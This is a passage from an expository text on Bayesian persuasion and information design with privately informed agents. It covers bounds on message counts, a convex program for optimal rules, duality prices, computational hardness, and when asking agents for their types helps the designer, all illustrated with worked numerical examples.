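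With two states, the bound is |Θ| + 2, the same as Candogan and Strack's, because a belief about two states is a single number, like a posterior mean. With *N* states, a belief has *N* − 1 independent numbers, and the designer must make each average to its prior value. If demand had 100 possible levels and a single firm had two possible costs, Doval and Skreta's bound would be 102 messages for each cost. When demand is continuous and payoffs are linear, Candogan and Strack's bound is four, but it applies to each pooling interval separately.

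If payoffs are linear and the agent has no private type, Whitmeyer and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions*, show that a designer with *N* states needs at most *N* messages. They do so by splitting a rule with too many messages into simpler ones. In their example, the state is 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the designer uses four posterior means. Her distribution is a mixture of two others, each with only three of these means:

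| Posterior mean | Original | Mixture part with weight 4/7 | Mixture part with weight 3/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| 3/4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.467 |
| 5/6 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0 |

At least one of the two parts must be as good for the designer as the original.

The designer often needs fewer messages than these bounds allow. Doval and Skreta return to the prosecutor example and give the judge another source of information. She has time to consult only one source, so the prosecutor must offer her an investigation at least as useful as her other source. With two states and one constraint, the bound is three messages, but they show that two are always enough. This also follows from the argument about merging messages, since the judge has only two actions and merging all the messages after which she would convict changes neither her payoff nor the prosecutor's.

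Suppose the judge could use her own source to reach the right verdict for 80 of the 100 defendants. The prosecutor can then have at most 20 of the 70 innocent defendants convicted, so he gets 50 convictions instead of 60. His investigation returns *g* for every guilty defendant and for 2/7 of the innocent ones, and after *g* the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.6.

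## How can an optimal rule be computed?

With one agent and finitely many actions, the designer can find her best rule by solving a single optimisation problem in the probabilities *p* and the amounts *z*. Candogan and Strack set up this problem so that standard software can solve it, even though the state has infinitely many values.

### The program for one agent

Suppose the designer's payoff v(a, θ) depends only on the agent's action and type, as when a seller counts the units sold. She wants to maximise

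Σ_θ φ(θ) Σ_a p(a, θ) · v(a, θ).

The agent's payoff from each action is linear in the average state, so the averages at which a given action is best form an interval. We can number each type's actions so that higher-numbered ones are best at higher averages. The higher-numbered action is to order stock for the umbrella seller, and not to order for the sun-cream seller.

The buyer who knows his taste θ but not the good's quality shows what these intervals look like. He buys one unit when the average quality reaches 5/6 − θ and two when it reaches 10/9 − θ:

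| Taste | Buys one unit from | Buys two units from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| 0.45 | 0.383 | 0.661 |
| 0.6 | 0.233 | 0.511 |

Action *a* is best for type θ on the interval from b(a − 1, θ) to b(a, θ). The designer faces three groups of constraints.

For each type, the *p*'s and *z*'s must satisfy the inequalities for a mean-preserving contraction, so that some signal can produce the averages. Because later actions go with higher averages, the designer knows which recommendation will have the highest mean and needs only one inequality per action.

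**Obedience.** The average state after each recommendation must lie in the interval where that action is best:

b(a − 1, θ) · p(a, θ) ≤ z(a, θ) ≤ b(a, θ) · p(a, θ).

**Honesty.** Suppose type θ claims to be θ′ and hears "choose a′". He then picks whichever action *a* pays him most. The designer introduces an extra variable y(a′, θ, θ′) for what he gets on these occasions and requires, for every *a*,

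u₁(a, θ) · z(a′, θ′) + u₂(a, θ) · p(a′, θ′) ≤ y(a′, θ, θ′).

She then requires that the lie be worth no more than honesty:

Σ_a′ y(a′, θ, θ′) ≤ Σ_a [u₁(a, θ) · z(a, θ) + u₂(a, θ) · p(a, θ)].

The first line makes each *y* at least as large as the liar's best payoff after that recommendation. If the second line also holds, an agent cannot gain by lying, whether or not they then follow the recommendation. Conversely, if an agent cannot gain by lying, setting each *y* equal to the liar's best payoff satisfies both lines.

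The extra variables *y* greatly reduce the number of conditions. With three actions, a liar has 27 plans for reacting to recommendations, and the *y*'s replace the 27 conditions, one for each plan, with ten. With ten actions, they replace ten billion conditions with 101.

Once the designer has a solution, she recommends action *a* to type θ with probability p(a, θ), so that the average state given this recommendation is z(a, θ)/p(a, θ). She constructs a laminar partition that produces these averages. Candogan and Strack prove that this mechanism is optimal. They also note that she can add a condition for a type with an outside option, and that the method still works if she can charge the agent money.

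### Why not use the means themselves?

The designer chooses *z*, the product of each recommendation's probability and its mean *m*, because the problem would not be convex if she chose *m* directly. A set is convex if it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. When the designer maximises a linear payoff over a convex set, a rule that beats all nearby rules also beats all distant ones, so a solver that keeps improving the rule will reach the best one.

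Take a uniform state and two rules that each recommend "act" or "don't act":

| | Probability of "act" | Mean after "act" | Mean after "don't act" | *z* for "act" | *z* for "don't act" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Rule 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Averaging the probabilities and the means gives "act" with probability 0.4 and mean 0.75, and "don't act" with probability 0.6 and mean 0.375. The overall mean would then be 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.525, but the state's mean is 0.5, so no signal can produce these means with these probabilities.

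If we average the probabilities and the *z*'s instead, we get 0.27 and 0.23, which add up to 0.5. The designer can implement this average by secretly tossing a fair coin to choose between rule 1 and rule 2, and telling the agent only the recommendation. An agent who was willing to be honest and comply under both rules is still willing, because hiding the result of the toss from him can't make lying or disobeying more attractive.

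### Checking a small case by hand

We can apply the program to the receiver whose cost of acting is 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, when ω is uniform and the sender wants him to act. The variables p₆ and z₆ describe the recommendation to act given to the low-cost type, and p₈ and z₈ describe the one given to the high-cost type. The sender's payoff is (p₆ + p₈)/2.

The best rule we found for her earlier has p₆ = 0.6 and z₆ = 0.42 for the low-cost type, and p₈ = 0.3 and z₈ = 0.24 for the high-cost type. It gives her a payoff of 0.45.

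To prove that no rule does better, we only need three of the program's constraints:

- 0.8 · p₈ ≤ z₈, because the high-cost type must be willing to act when told to.
- z₈ − 0.6 · p₈ ≤ z₆ − 0.6 · p₆, because the low-cost type must not gain by claiming the higher cost.
- z₆ ≤ 0.18 + 0.4 · p₆, because of feasibility. An agent with a cost of 0.4 who saw ω would earn 0.6²/2 = 0.18, and he can't earn more than that from a recommendation.

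Adding the three inequalities and cancelling gives 0.2 · (p₆ + p₈) ≤ 0.18, so the average probability of acting is at most 0.45. A rule that reaches 0.45 must satisfy all three with equality, so its *p*'s and *z*'s are the ones we found.

The *y*'s confirm that no lie pays, although the low-cost type is exactly indifferent between telling the truth and lying:

| True cost | Claimed cost | Payoff from acting after "act" | Payoff from acting after "don't act" | *y*'s | Best payoff from lying | Payoff from honesty |
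|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.06 | −0.16 | 0.06 and 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.24 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here is how the best rule compares with the alternatives:

| | Low-cost type acts | High-cost type acts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender reveals nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She reveals ω | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| She asks for the cost and uses the best rule | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
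| She knows the cost | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

### Proving a rule optimal with prices

The three inequalities are an example of duality. The problem of finding the best rule has a dual, which is to find the lowest upper bound on what any rule can earn. If a rule earns exactly the amount of an upper bound, the rule is the best and the bound is the lowest.

Economists interpret the dual as a problem about prices. *Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) uses the example of a school that wants an employer to hire its student. The student is good with probability 0.2, and the employer hires if it thinks this probability is at least 0.5. The employer also interviews the student. Suppose the interview gives the right verdict with probability 0.75. The school can give an A, which persuades the employer even after a bad interview, a B, which persuades it only after a good one, or a C, which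 never does.

For these grades to be persuasive, 75 percent of students with an A and 25 percent of students with a B must be good. Because good students are scarce, the school should use the grade that yields more jobs per good student. An A always leads to a job and requires 0.75 of a good student on average, so it yields 1.33 jobs per good student. A B leads to a job only after a good interview, which happens with probability 0.375, but it requires only 0.25 of a good student, so it yields 1.5. The school should therefore give Bs to 80 percent of students, and 30 percent of all students get hired. One more good student would add 1.5 jobs. If interviews were right only 60 percent of the time, an A would yield 1.67 jobs per good student and a B only 1.2, so the school should give As instead.

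With a continuous state, there is a price for each value of ω. Consider a sender who faces the receiver with a cost of 0.6 or 0.8 but can't ask for it, so that both types see the same message. If the message has mean *m*, her payoff V(m) is 0 when *m* is below 0.6, 0.5 when it is from 0.6 up to 0.8, and 1 when it is at least 0.8. As prices, we can use

π(m) = max{0, 2.5 · (m − 0.4)}.

This is the line through the two corners of V, at (0.6, 0.5) and (0.8, 1), cut off at zero. It is never below V and it is convex, so for any signal

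E[V(m)] ≤ E[π(m)] ≤ E[π(ω)] = 2.5 × 0.18 = 0.45.

The first step holds because π is at least V everywhere, and the second follows from Jensen's inequality. So no public signal can yield more than 0.45.

The prices also tell us how to earn 0.45, because both steps must then be equalities. The first requires the sender to use only means at which π equals V, which are 0.6, 0.8 and anything up to 0.4. The second requires her never to pool states from opposite sides of 0.4, where π has its kink. The states above 0.4 average 0.7, so she has to divide them equally between messages with means of 0.6 and 0.8. One way is to send the higher message when ω is between 0.65 and 0.95 and the lower one for the other states above 0.4. Both types then act exactly as they do under the best rule with reports. (This is no coincidence, because asking for types doesn't help in problems of this kind with two actions.)

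The same function π works when the sender can ask the agent for his cost, if we also put a multiplier of 2.5 on the low-cost type's incentive constraint. We add to the sender's payoff 2.5 times what the low-cost type earns by being honest, and subtract 2.5 times what he would earn by claiming the higher cost. This never lowers her payoff under an incentive-compatible rule, so a bound on the adjusted payoff is also a bound on the true one. A message to the low-cost type with mean *m* of at least 0.6 adds 0.5 + 2.5 · (m − 0.6) = π(m) to the adjusted payoff, and one with a lower mean adds nothing. A message to the high-cost type never adds a positive amount, because 0.5 − 2.5 · (m − 0.6) is zero at 0.8 and negative above it. The bound is again 0.45.

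In *The persuasion duality*, Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024) explain these prices with a story about a producer and a wholesaler. The producer owns the states as raw materials, and each message uses up some of them and brings in income. The wholesaler offers to buy all the states at prices high enough that no message would earn the producer more than selling the states it uses. The wholesaler chooses the prices that minimize its total payment, which then equals the most the producer could have earned from messages. When only the average state matters, the prices must be convex, because otherwise the producer could pool states and sell the mixture for more than its parts. In *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, Dworczak and Martini (2019) instead treat the sender as a consumer who buys beliefs and pays with the prior distribution.

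In the story, the state ω = 1 has a price of 1.5, although the sender can't earn more than 1 in it. The price is higher because she can pool this very good state with worse ones and still persuade the receiver. States below 0.4 are worth nothing to her.

Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that optimal prices exist if the designer's payoff is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes with beliefs at no more than some fixed rate. V jumps at 0.6 and 0.8, so their theorem doesn't guarantee optimal prices for it. The bound of 0.45 is still valid, because their *Online Appendix* (2023) shows that any convex Lipschitz prices above a bounded payoff give an upper bound, even if the payoff jumps.

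Optimal prices don't always exist. The *Online Appendix* considers a uniform state and a designer who earns 1 only if the agent believes that ω is 0 or 1 with equal probability. She can't produce this belief, because ω is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so she earns 0. To prove this, we need prices that average at least 1 over the two end states and aren't negative anywhere. By making prices high only very near the two ends, we can bring their average over all states as close to 0 as we like, but never to 0.

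In Kolotilin's model, which has a continuous state and a receiver with two actions, optimal prices always exist. He uses them to work out when simple policies are optimal. For example, if payoffs depend only on the average state, revealing everything is optimal if and only if the sender's payoff is convex in that average.

### Several agents

With several agents, the mediator chooses a *p* and a *z* for each action profile and each type profile. The payoffs and the honesty conditions are still linear, with the *y*'s used as before. Feasibility is harder, because Candogan and Strack need to know which recommendations have the highest means before they can write down the inequalities. The numbering of actions determines this when there is one agent, but with two firms, nobody knows in advance whether average demand should be higher when the mediator recommends (1, 1) or (2, 0).

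Candogan and Strack therefore split the problem in two. In the outer problem, they try out different orderings of the action profiles. In the inner problem, they fix an ordering and find the best *p*'s and *z*'s that respect it. If the ordering puts *a* above *a′*, this requires

z(a, θ) · p(a′, θ) ≥ z(a′, θ) · p(a, θ).

This condition multiplies variables together, which makes the inner problem non-convex. Suppose that under one rule *a* has a mean of 0.8 and probability 0.1, while *a′* has a mean of 0.6 and probability 0.5. Under another rule, *a* has a mean of 0.5 and probability 0.5, while *a′* has a mean of 0.4 and probability 0.1. Both rules put *a* above *a′*. But if the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between the rules, *a* has a mean of 0.55 and *a′* has a mean of about 0.57, so the order reverses.

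A solver can still find a locally optimal rule, meaning one at least as good as any nearby rule, and Candogan and Strack have a test that can show it is optimal overall. They check whether any ordering condition holds with equality. If none does, dropping these conditions doesn't change which nearby rules are allowed, so the rule is still locally optimal. The problem without these conditions is convex, so the rule is optimal there and therefore in the inner problem. The solutions passed this test in all of their numerical experiments.

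Two firms with three possible outputs have nine output pairs, which can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways for each pair of costs. Candogan and Strack reduced this number to two by assuming that average demand is higher when total output is higher, and is the same for (2, 0) and (0, 2). They checked numerically that the first assumption does not worsen the optimum. The solver then needed about 20 milliseconds for most of the objectives they tried.

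The mediator can also avoid trying different orderings by imposing the feasibility inequality on every group of output pairs, not only on those at the top of some ordering. This is valid because no group of recommendations can collect more ω than the top states with the same total probability, whatever the means are. Each inequality describes a convex set, and together they include the ones for the correct ordering, so the whole problem is convex. It follows that a solution that passes Candogan and Strack's test for one ordering is optimal among all rules, and the mediator need not try the others. There are 510 such groups for each pair of costs, excluding the empty group and the full one, and the number of inequalities roughly doubles with each additional action profile. But the mediator can start with a few, solve the problem, sort the resulting means, and add any inequality that the solution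 violates.

The program becomes very large with many agents, however we write it. If there are ten firms, each with three possible outputs and two possible costs, there are 59,049 output profiles and 1,024 cost profiles, so the program has more than 60 million *p*'s and as many *z*'s.

### How hard is the problem when payoffs aren't linear?

Computer scientists usually study persuasion with finitely many states and with payoffs that can depend on the state in any way. They ask whether an algorithm can find the best rule in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a problem is NP-hard, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

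Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, prove that with one receiver who reports his type, the sender can find an optimal rule in polynomial time by solving a linear program. Its variables are the probability of each recommendation for each type and state, plus extra variables like the *y*'s. With 100 states, ten types and three actions, the program has 3,000 probabilities and 270 extra variables.

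If the sender can't ask for the type, it is NP-hard to find an optimal rule, or even one that always earns some fixed fraction of the optimum, however small. The problem is harder than when she can ask, even though she has fewer rules to choose from, because she may need many more messages. If the receiver has reported his type, she can merge all messages that lead this type to the same action, which also makes lying less attractive. If he hasn't, merging two messages that lead one type to the same action can change what another type does. She may therefore need a separate message for every way of assigning actions to types. With three actions, there are 59,049 assignments for ten types and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

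This hardness disappears when payoffs are linear in a one-dimensional state. Each type's action then depends only on the average state, and a type with three actions switches at no more than two cutoffs. Ten such types have at most 20 cutoffs between 0 and 1, so at most 21 lists matter, apart from ties at the cutoffs. Candogan and Strack note that the designer can find the best public rule by replacing all the types with a single representative agent, which removes the honesty conditions.

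Type reports also help a sender who doesn't know how likely each type is. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender who repeatedly faces a receiver whose type an adversary picks each round. The gap between the sender's total payoff and that of the best fixed rule in hindsight grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so her average loss per round shrinks to zero. The computation in each round takes polynomial time with type reports, but may take exponential time without them.

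Castiglioni and colleagues also study several receivers who each have two actions and don't care what the others do. This rules out competing firms, but it fits a seller who advertises to unrelated customers. The sender prefers more receivers to act, and her payoff depends on which of them do. She has to choose a probability for every possible group of receivers, and 30 receivers already form more than a billion groups. Whether she can find the best rule anyway depends on her payoff:

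| The sender's payoff | What an algorithm can do in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Supermodular (each extra receiver adds more when more others act) | Find the optimum |
| Anonymous (only the number who act matters) | Find the optimum |
| Submodular (each extra receiver adds less when more others act) | Earn at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63 percent, minus an error as small as she likes |

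In the first two cases, the algorithm avoids listing every group by repeatedly finding the one worth most to the sender after adding a weight for each receiver. Finding this group is easy for these payoffs. In the third case, 63 percent is the best guarantee possible unless P = NP. This limit already applies when the sender knows every receiver's type and there are only two states, so private types don't cause it.

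In these results, polynomial time means polynomial in the number of type profiles that can occur. With 20 receivers who each have two possible types, drawn independently, there are more than a million such profiles.

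## What does the designer gain by asking agents for their types?

Sometimes the designer gains nothing by asking. If there is one agent with two actions, and his type is just his cost of acting, a designer who sends every type the same message can do as well as one who asks. With a third action, asking can help. In the worst case, a designer who can't ask gets only 1/*n* of the payoff she could get by asking, where *n* is the number of types.

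### With two actions, a public signal is enough

A rule that asks agents for their types offers them a menu of signals about the state ω, and each agent makes the report that gets him the signal he likes best. Kolotilin and colleagues study such menus for a receiver who earns ω − *r* from acting, where his type *r* is between 0 and 1. They prove that for any menu there is a public signal that gives every type the same payoff and the same probability of acting.

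Suppose ω is uniform on [0, 1] and the menu has two signals. Signal A reveals whether ω is between 0.3 and 0.9, and signal B reveals whether it is between 0.75 and 0.95. The receiver's best choice depends on his cost:

| Cost *r* | What the receiver does | Probability that he acts | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.35 | Always acts, whatever he hears | 1 | 0.5 − r |
| 0.35 to 0.475 | Picks A and acts if ω is in its range | 0.6 | 0.36 − 0.6r |
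| 0.475 to 0.85 | Picks B and acts if ω is in its range | 0.2 | 0.17 − 0.2r |
| Above 0.85 | Never acts | 0 | 0 |

The sender can't reproduce this by publishing both signals. A receiver with a cost of 0.5 would then act whenever either signal was favourable, which is 65 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. A receiver with a cost of 0.3 would stop acting when both were unfavourable, because ω then averages only 0.27.

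But a different public signal works. It has three messages:

| States | Average state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 0.275 to 0.675 | 0.475 | 0.4 |
| All others | 0.35 | 0.4 |

A receiver with a cost of 0.5 acts only after the message with mean 0.85, so he still acts 20 percent of the time. A receiver with a cost of 0.4 acts after the messages with means 0.475 and 0.85, so he acts 60 percent of the time. A receiver with a cost of 0.3 always acts.

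We can find such a signal for any menu:

1. Whatever the receiver picks from the menu and however he responds, he earns *p* − *q* · *r*, where *q* is the probability that he acts and *p* is the average amount of ω he collects. Each plan is therefore a straight line in *r*. He chooses the highest line at his own cost, so his payoff U(r) is a convex function, and its slope is minus the probability that he acts.
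2. Under a public signal, the receiver acts when the posterior mean is above *r*. To match the menu, the probability of a mean above *r* must equal the probability that a receiver with cost *r* acts. This probability falls as *r* rises, so it defines a proper distribution of posterior means.
3. A signal can produce this distribution if it has the right mean and no agent with a cutoff payoff would earn more from it than from seeing ω. Here, those agents are the receivers themselves. They earn U(r), the same as from the menu, and no menu can be worth more than seeing ω. A receiver with a cost of 0 always acts and earns the average of ω, so the mean is right too.

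Asking for reports also leaves the sender's payoff unchanged if it depends only on how often each type acts and how much the type earns. This is why she earned 0.45 with or without reports when the cost was 0.6 or 0.8.

Kolotilin and colleagues extend the result to types who want to act in opposite states, such as the umbrella seller and the sun-cream seller. The sun-cream seller acts when the mean *m* is below his cutoff *t*, so he earns max(0, t − m), which equals max(0, m − t) + t − m. Since *m* has the same average under every signal, he ranks signals exactly as an umbrella seller with the same cutoff does.

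The theorem applies to a government that can shut down media outlets. Each outlet endorses the government if the state of affairs is above the outlet's threshold and criticises it otherwise, and each citizen decides whether to support the government. The theorem implies that the government would gain nothing by forcing each citizen to choose a single outlet and stopping citizens from sharing what they learn.

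### When the type is information about the state

Guo and Shmaya study a sender who wants a receiver to accept a project, where the receiver's type is his private information about the project's quality. They assume that a higher type is relatively more likely when quality is higher, so higher types are more optimistic. Under the sender's best disclosure rule, each type accepts when the quality lies in an interval, and a more optimistic type's interval contains a less optimistic type's.

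In their example, a platform promotes a product whose quality *s* is uniform on [0, 1], and a customer earns *s* − 0.75 from buying it. The customer is an optimist with probability *s* and a pessimist otherwise. We solved for the best intervals and found that both types buy when quality is between about 0.66 and 0.88. Only the optimist buys when it is between about 0.45 and 0.66 or above 0.88.

| Platform's rule | Probability of a sale |
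|---|---|
| Both types buy when quality is above 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Only the optimist buys, when quality is above 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Nested intervals | 0.45 |
| The platform knows the type and persuades each separately | 0.48 |

The platform leaves the best products out of the message that persuades the pessimist. He thinks such products are unlikely, so leaving them out barely lowers the message's value to him. The platform instead pools them with mediocre products, and the optimist still buys because he thinks the best products are fairly likely. *Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure* (Guo, Li and Shi, 2025) also finds nested intervals, under some conditions, for a seller who sets prices and discloses information to a buyer with two possible types.

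The platform can announce publicly which of the three groups the quality is in, and Guo and Shmaya prove that it can't do better by asking for the customer's type. Their result holds more generally if two conditions are met:

- All types agree on which qualities are worth accepting, and a more optimistic type puts relatively more weight on high qualities.
- The receiver's payoff from accepting rises with quality relative to the sender's.

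The receivers in Kolotilin and colleagues' model have different costs, so they don't satisfy the condition that all types agree. Guo and Shmaya mention an example in which the receiver has both a private cost and a private clue. Asking for his type helps the designer in that example, even though he has only two actions.

Guo and Shmaya's claim is weaker than that of Kolotilin and colleagues. They show that the sender's *best* outcome is available publicly, but other outcomes may not be. Suppose quality is −1000, 1 or 10, and the receiver earns that amount by accepting. The types have these beliefs:

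| | Quality −1000 | Quality 1 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5/11 | 5/11 | 1/11 |
| Pessimist | 20/41 | 20/41 | 1/41 |

The sender tells a self-declared optimist only whether quality is 10, and a self-declared pessimist only whether it is 1. Both types report honestly, because the optimist earns 10/11 by telling the truth and 5/11 by lying, while the pessimist earns 20/41 by telling the truth and 10/41 by lying. The optimist accepts with probability 1/11 and the pessimist with probability 20/41.

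No public signal produces these probabilities. The optimist is willing to accept after any message that persuades the pessimist. For the pessimist to accept with probability 20/41, he must accept about 95 percent of the time when quality is 1, and the optimist would then accept with probability above 0.4. This doesn't contradict Guo and Shmaya's theorem, because the sender doesn't want the optimist to accept as rarely as these probabilities require.

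### Why a third action makes a difference

Suppose an agent can buy zero, one or two units. The first unit earns him ω − x₁ and the second earns him ω − x₂, where his type determines the cutoffs x₁ and x₂. Let ω be uniform on [0, 1], and consider three types:

| Type | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The designer offers a choice of two signals. One reveals whether ω is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.6, or above 0.6, which is all that X needs to know. The other does the same for Y with the cutoffs 0.4 and 0.8.

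Z would like to use 0.2 as the cutoff for his first unit and 0.8 for his second, because these are closest to his own. But he has to choose one signal, so one of his cutoffs is off by 0.05 and the other by 0.15. He loses d²/2 from a cutoff that is off by *d*, so with either signal he loses 0.0125 compared with knowing ω. Any public signal that gave X and Y everything they need would show where ω lies relative to all four cutoffs. Z could then use 0.2 and 0.8 and lose only 0.0025.

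With two actions, this can't happen, because the agent has only one cutoff and picks the signal that is best at that cutoff. Kolotilin and colleagues give a more general example of this kind. In the supplement to their published paper, they also show that with more than two actions, a sender who asks agents for their types can earn strictly more. As with the firm that could make a small investment, a public signal lets an agent combine advice meant for different types.

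### A buyer who can buy two units

In Candogan and Strack's example, the buyer's taste θ is 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6 with equal probability, and quality ω is uniform on [0, 1]. The *a*-th unit is worth (θ + ω) · max{5 − a, 0} to him and costs 10/3. He never buys a third unit, because it is worth at most (0.6 + 1) · 2 = 3.2, which is less than 10/3. The seller wants to sell as many units as possible.

Solving the convex program from the last section gives the best rule, with rounded cutoffs:

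| Taste | Buys nothing | Buys one unit | Buys two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 0.16, and 0.94 to 1 | 0.16 to 0.79, and 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| 0.45 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.61, and 0.71 to 1 | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.06 | Never | 0.06 to 1 |

When quality is between 0.79 and 0.83, the buyer with the middle taste buys less than the buyer with the lowest. The intervals therefore aren't nested, unlike in Guo and Shmaya's model, where a higher type accepts whenever a lower type does. The buyer with the lowest taste buys nothing when quality is above 0.94, although he would want two units if he knew the quality.

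The seller gives up these sales to keep buyers with the highest taste from lying. Suppose she told buyers with the lowest taste to buy nothing in the worst 22 percent of qualities, so that they bought nothing just as often as under the best rule. They would be happy with this. But a buyer with the highest taste would then claim to have the lowest, and avoid the worst 22 percent of qualities instead of the worst 6 percent. He would earn about 1.40 by lying, compared with 1.16 by being honest.

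Under the best rule, the designer sends "buy nothing" for some of the worst qualities and some of the best, which average 0.32. If the agent with the highest taste lies about his type and hears this message, he still buys one unit, because he wants one whenever average quality is above 0.233. He can no longer use the message to avoid bad products, because obeying it would also make him miss some of the best ones.

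### Who is tempted to imitate whom

The table shows what each type earns from each report if he then responds as well as he can:

| True taste | Claims 0.3 | Claims 0.45 | Claims 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.6 | 1.159 | 1.159 | 1.159 |

The buyer never gains by lying about their taste, but five lies leave them exactly as well off as the truth. In two of these, a buyer with the highest or middle taste claims to have the lowest. An incentive constraint binds when the agent is indifferent in this way, and it is non-local when the two types aren't neighbours, as with the highest and lowest tastes here.

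In ordinary screening, where a seller offers quantities at different prices, usually only the constraints between neighbouring types matter. Suppose a buyer with a middle taste is indifferent between a large package at a high price and a small one at a low price. A buyer with a higher taste values the extra units more, so he strictly prefers the large package. If he doesn't want to switch from his own package to the large one, he won't want to switch to the small one either.

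Here too, a higher taste makes each extra unit more valuable. But a buyer who lies doesn't have to buy what the seller recommends. If the buyer with the highest taste claims to have the lowest, he buys two units when he hears "one" and one unit when he hears "nothing". He doesn't buy what a buyer with the lowest taste would, so the argument about packages fails. The buyers with the middle and highest tastes are both indifferent between the middle taste's rule and the lowest taste's rule.

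### What the seller loses if she can't ask

The seller can't simply publish the three recommendations. If the buyer with the highest taste also saw the recommendation for the lowest taste, he would sometimes learn that quality is either between 0.06 and 0.16 or above 0.94. The average quality in these states is only a little above 0.4, as Candogan and Strack point out, so he would buy one unit instead of two.

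The best public rule is to reveal only whether quality is above 1/15, or about 0.067. Above this cutoff, quality averages 0.533. The buyer with the highest taste then buys two units, and the other types buy one each, so the three types buy four units between them. To prove that nothing public does better, we can use the prices

π(m) = max{0, (60/7) · (m − 1/15)}.

These are convex and never below the number of units the three types would buy at an average quality of *m*. Their average over all qualities is 3.733, exactly the number of units the rule sells to the three types on average (4 × 14/15).

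| | Taste 0.3 | Taste 0.45 | Taste 0.6 | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller reveals nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| She reveals the quality | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 0.956 |
| She uses the best public rule | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.87 | 1.244 |
| She asks for the taste | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.89 | 1.257 |
| She knows the taste | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.96 | 1.466 |

Asking the buyer about his taste increases sales by only about 1 percent. The seller would gain nearly 18 percent if she already knew his taste, but she loses almost all of that gain because she has to give him an incentive to report it truthfully.

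### A guarantee for public mechanisms

Candogan and Strack work out how much a designer could lose by not asking for the agent's type, when there is one agent and the designer's payoff is never negative.

Suppose there are *n* types, and type θ occurs with probability φ(θ). Under the best rule with reports, the designer earns v(θ) on average from type θ, so her total payoff is the sum of φ(θ) · v(θ) over all types. The largest of these *n* terms is at least 1/*n* of the total. Without asking for reports, the designer can send everybody the signal meant for the type with the largest term. That type behaves as before, so she earns the same amount from him. She earns at least zero from the others, so her payoff is at least 1/*n* of the optimum.

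The assumption about negative payoffs is necessary because the other types might otherwise respond to the signal in ways that reduce the designer's payoff by more than she gains from the chosen type.

For the three types of buyer, the guarantee is one third of the optimum. The highest-taste buyer accounts for half of all sales, so sending everybody his signal guarantees the seller half of the optimum. She would get 75 percent, because the middle-taste buyer would also buy a unit when quality is above the cutoff.

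### An example where the guarantee is all she gets

Candogan and Strack also construct problems in which no public mechanism earns more than 1/*n* of the optimum. In their construction with two types, each type occurs with probability 1/2 and the state is uniform on [0, 1]. Both types have the same payoffs, but the designer wants them to do different things.

The agent has 22 actions, and each one's payoff is linear in ω. The payoffs are such that his best payoff, when the average state is *m*, equals (m − 1/2)² at certain values of *m* and follows straight lines between them. The designer uses four messages for each type, each with probability 1/4:

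| Type 1: states | Average state | Type 2: states | Average state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.213, and 0.463 to 0.5 | 0.162 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.213 to 0.463 | 0.338 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 to 0.713, and 0.963 to 1 | 0.662 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.713 to 0.963 | 0.838 |

At each of these eight averages, the agent is indifferent between two actions. The designer earns 1 if he takes the one she prefers for his type and 0 otherwise. Since he is willing to take it, she always earns 1 if he reports his type honestly.

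He has no reason to lie. His payoff after each message is (m − 1/2)², and *m* averages 1/2, so his expected payoff is the variance of the average state. For type 1's messages, this is

(0.338² + 0.162² + 0.125² + 0.375²) / 4 = 19/256, or about 0.074.

The terms are the squared distances of the four averages from 1/2. Type 2's averages are 1 minus type 1's, so they are as far from 1/2 and the variance is again 19/256. Both types therefore earn 19/256 whichever type they report.

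With a public signal, both types have the same expected state after each message. No expected state makes both types willing to do what the designer wants, so she earns 1 from at most one type after any message. Since each type has probability 1/2, her expected payoff is at most 1/2.

The same construction works for any number n of types. As θ increases, type θ's messages reveal more about states below 1/2 and less about states above 1/2. The increase in variance from the lower half offsets the decrease from the upper half, and the total variance is (9n + 1)/(128n) for every type. The designer earns 1 if she can ask agents for their types and at most 1/n if she can't. By relabelling the actions, Candogan and Strack show that the same bound holds even if her payoff depends only on the agent's action and not on his type.

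### How much this matters in practice

The example shows that there is no better guarantee that depends only on the number of types. With 100 types, a designer who can't ask agents for their types might earn 1 percent of what she could earn by asking. The example doesn't show that losses like this are common.

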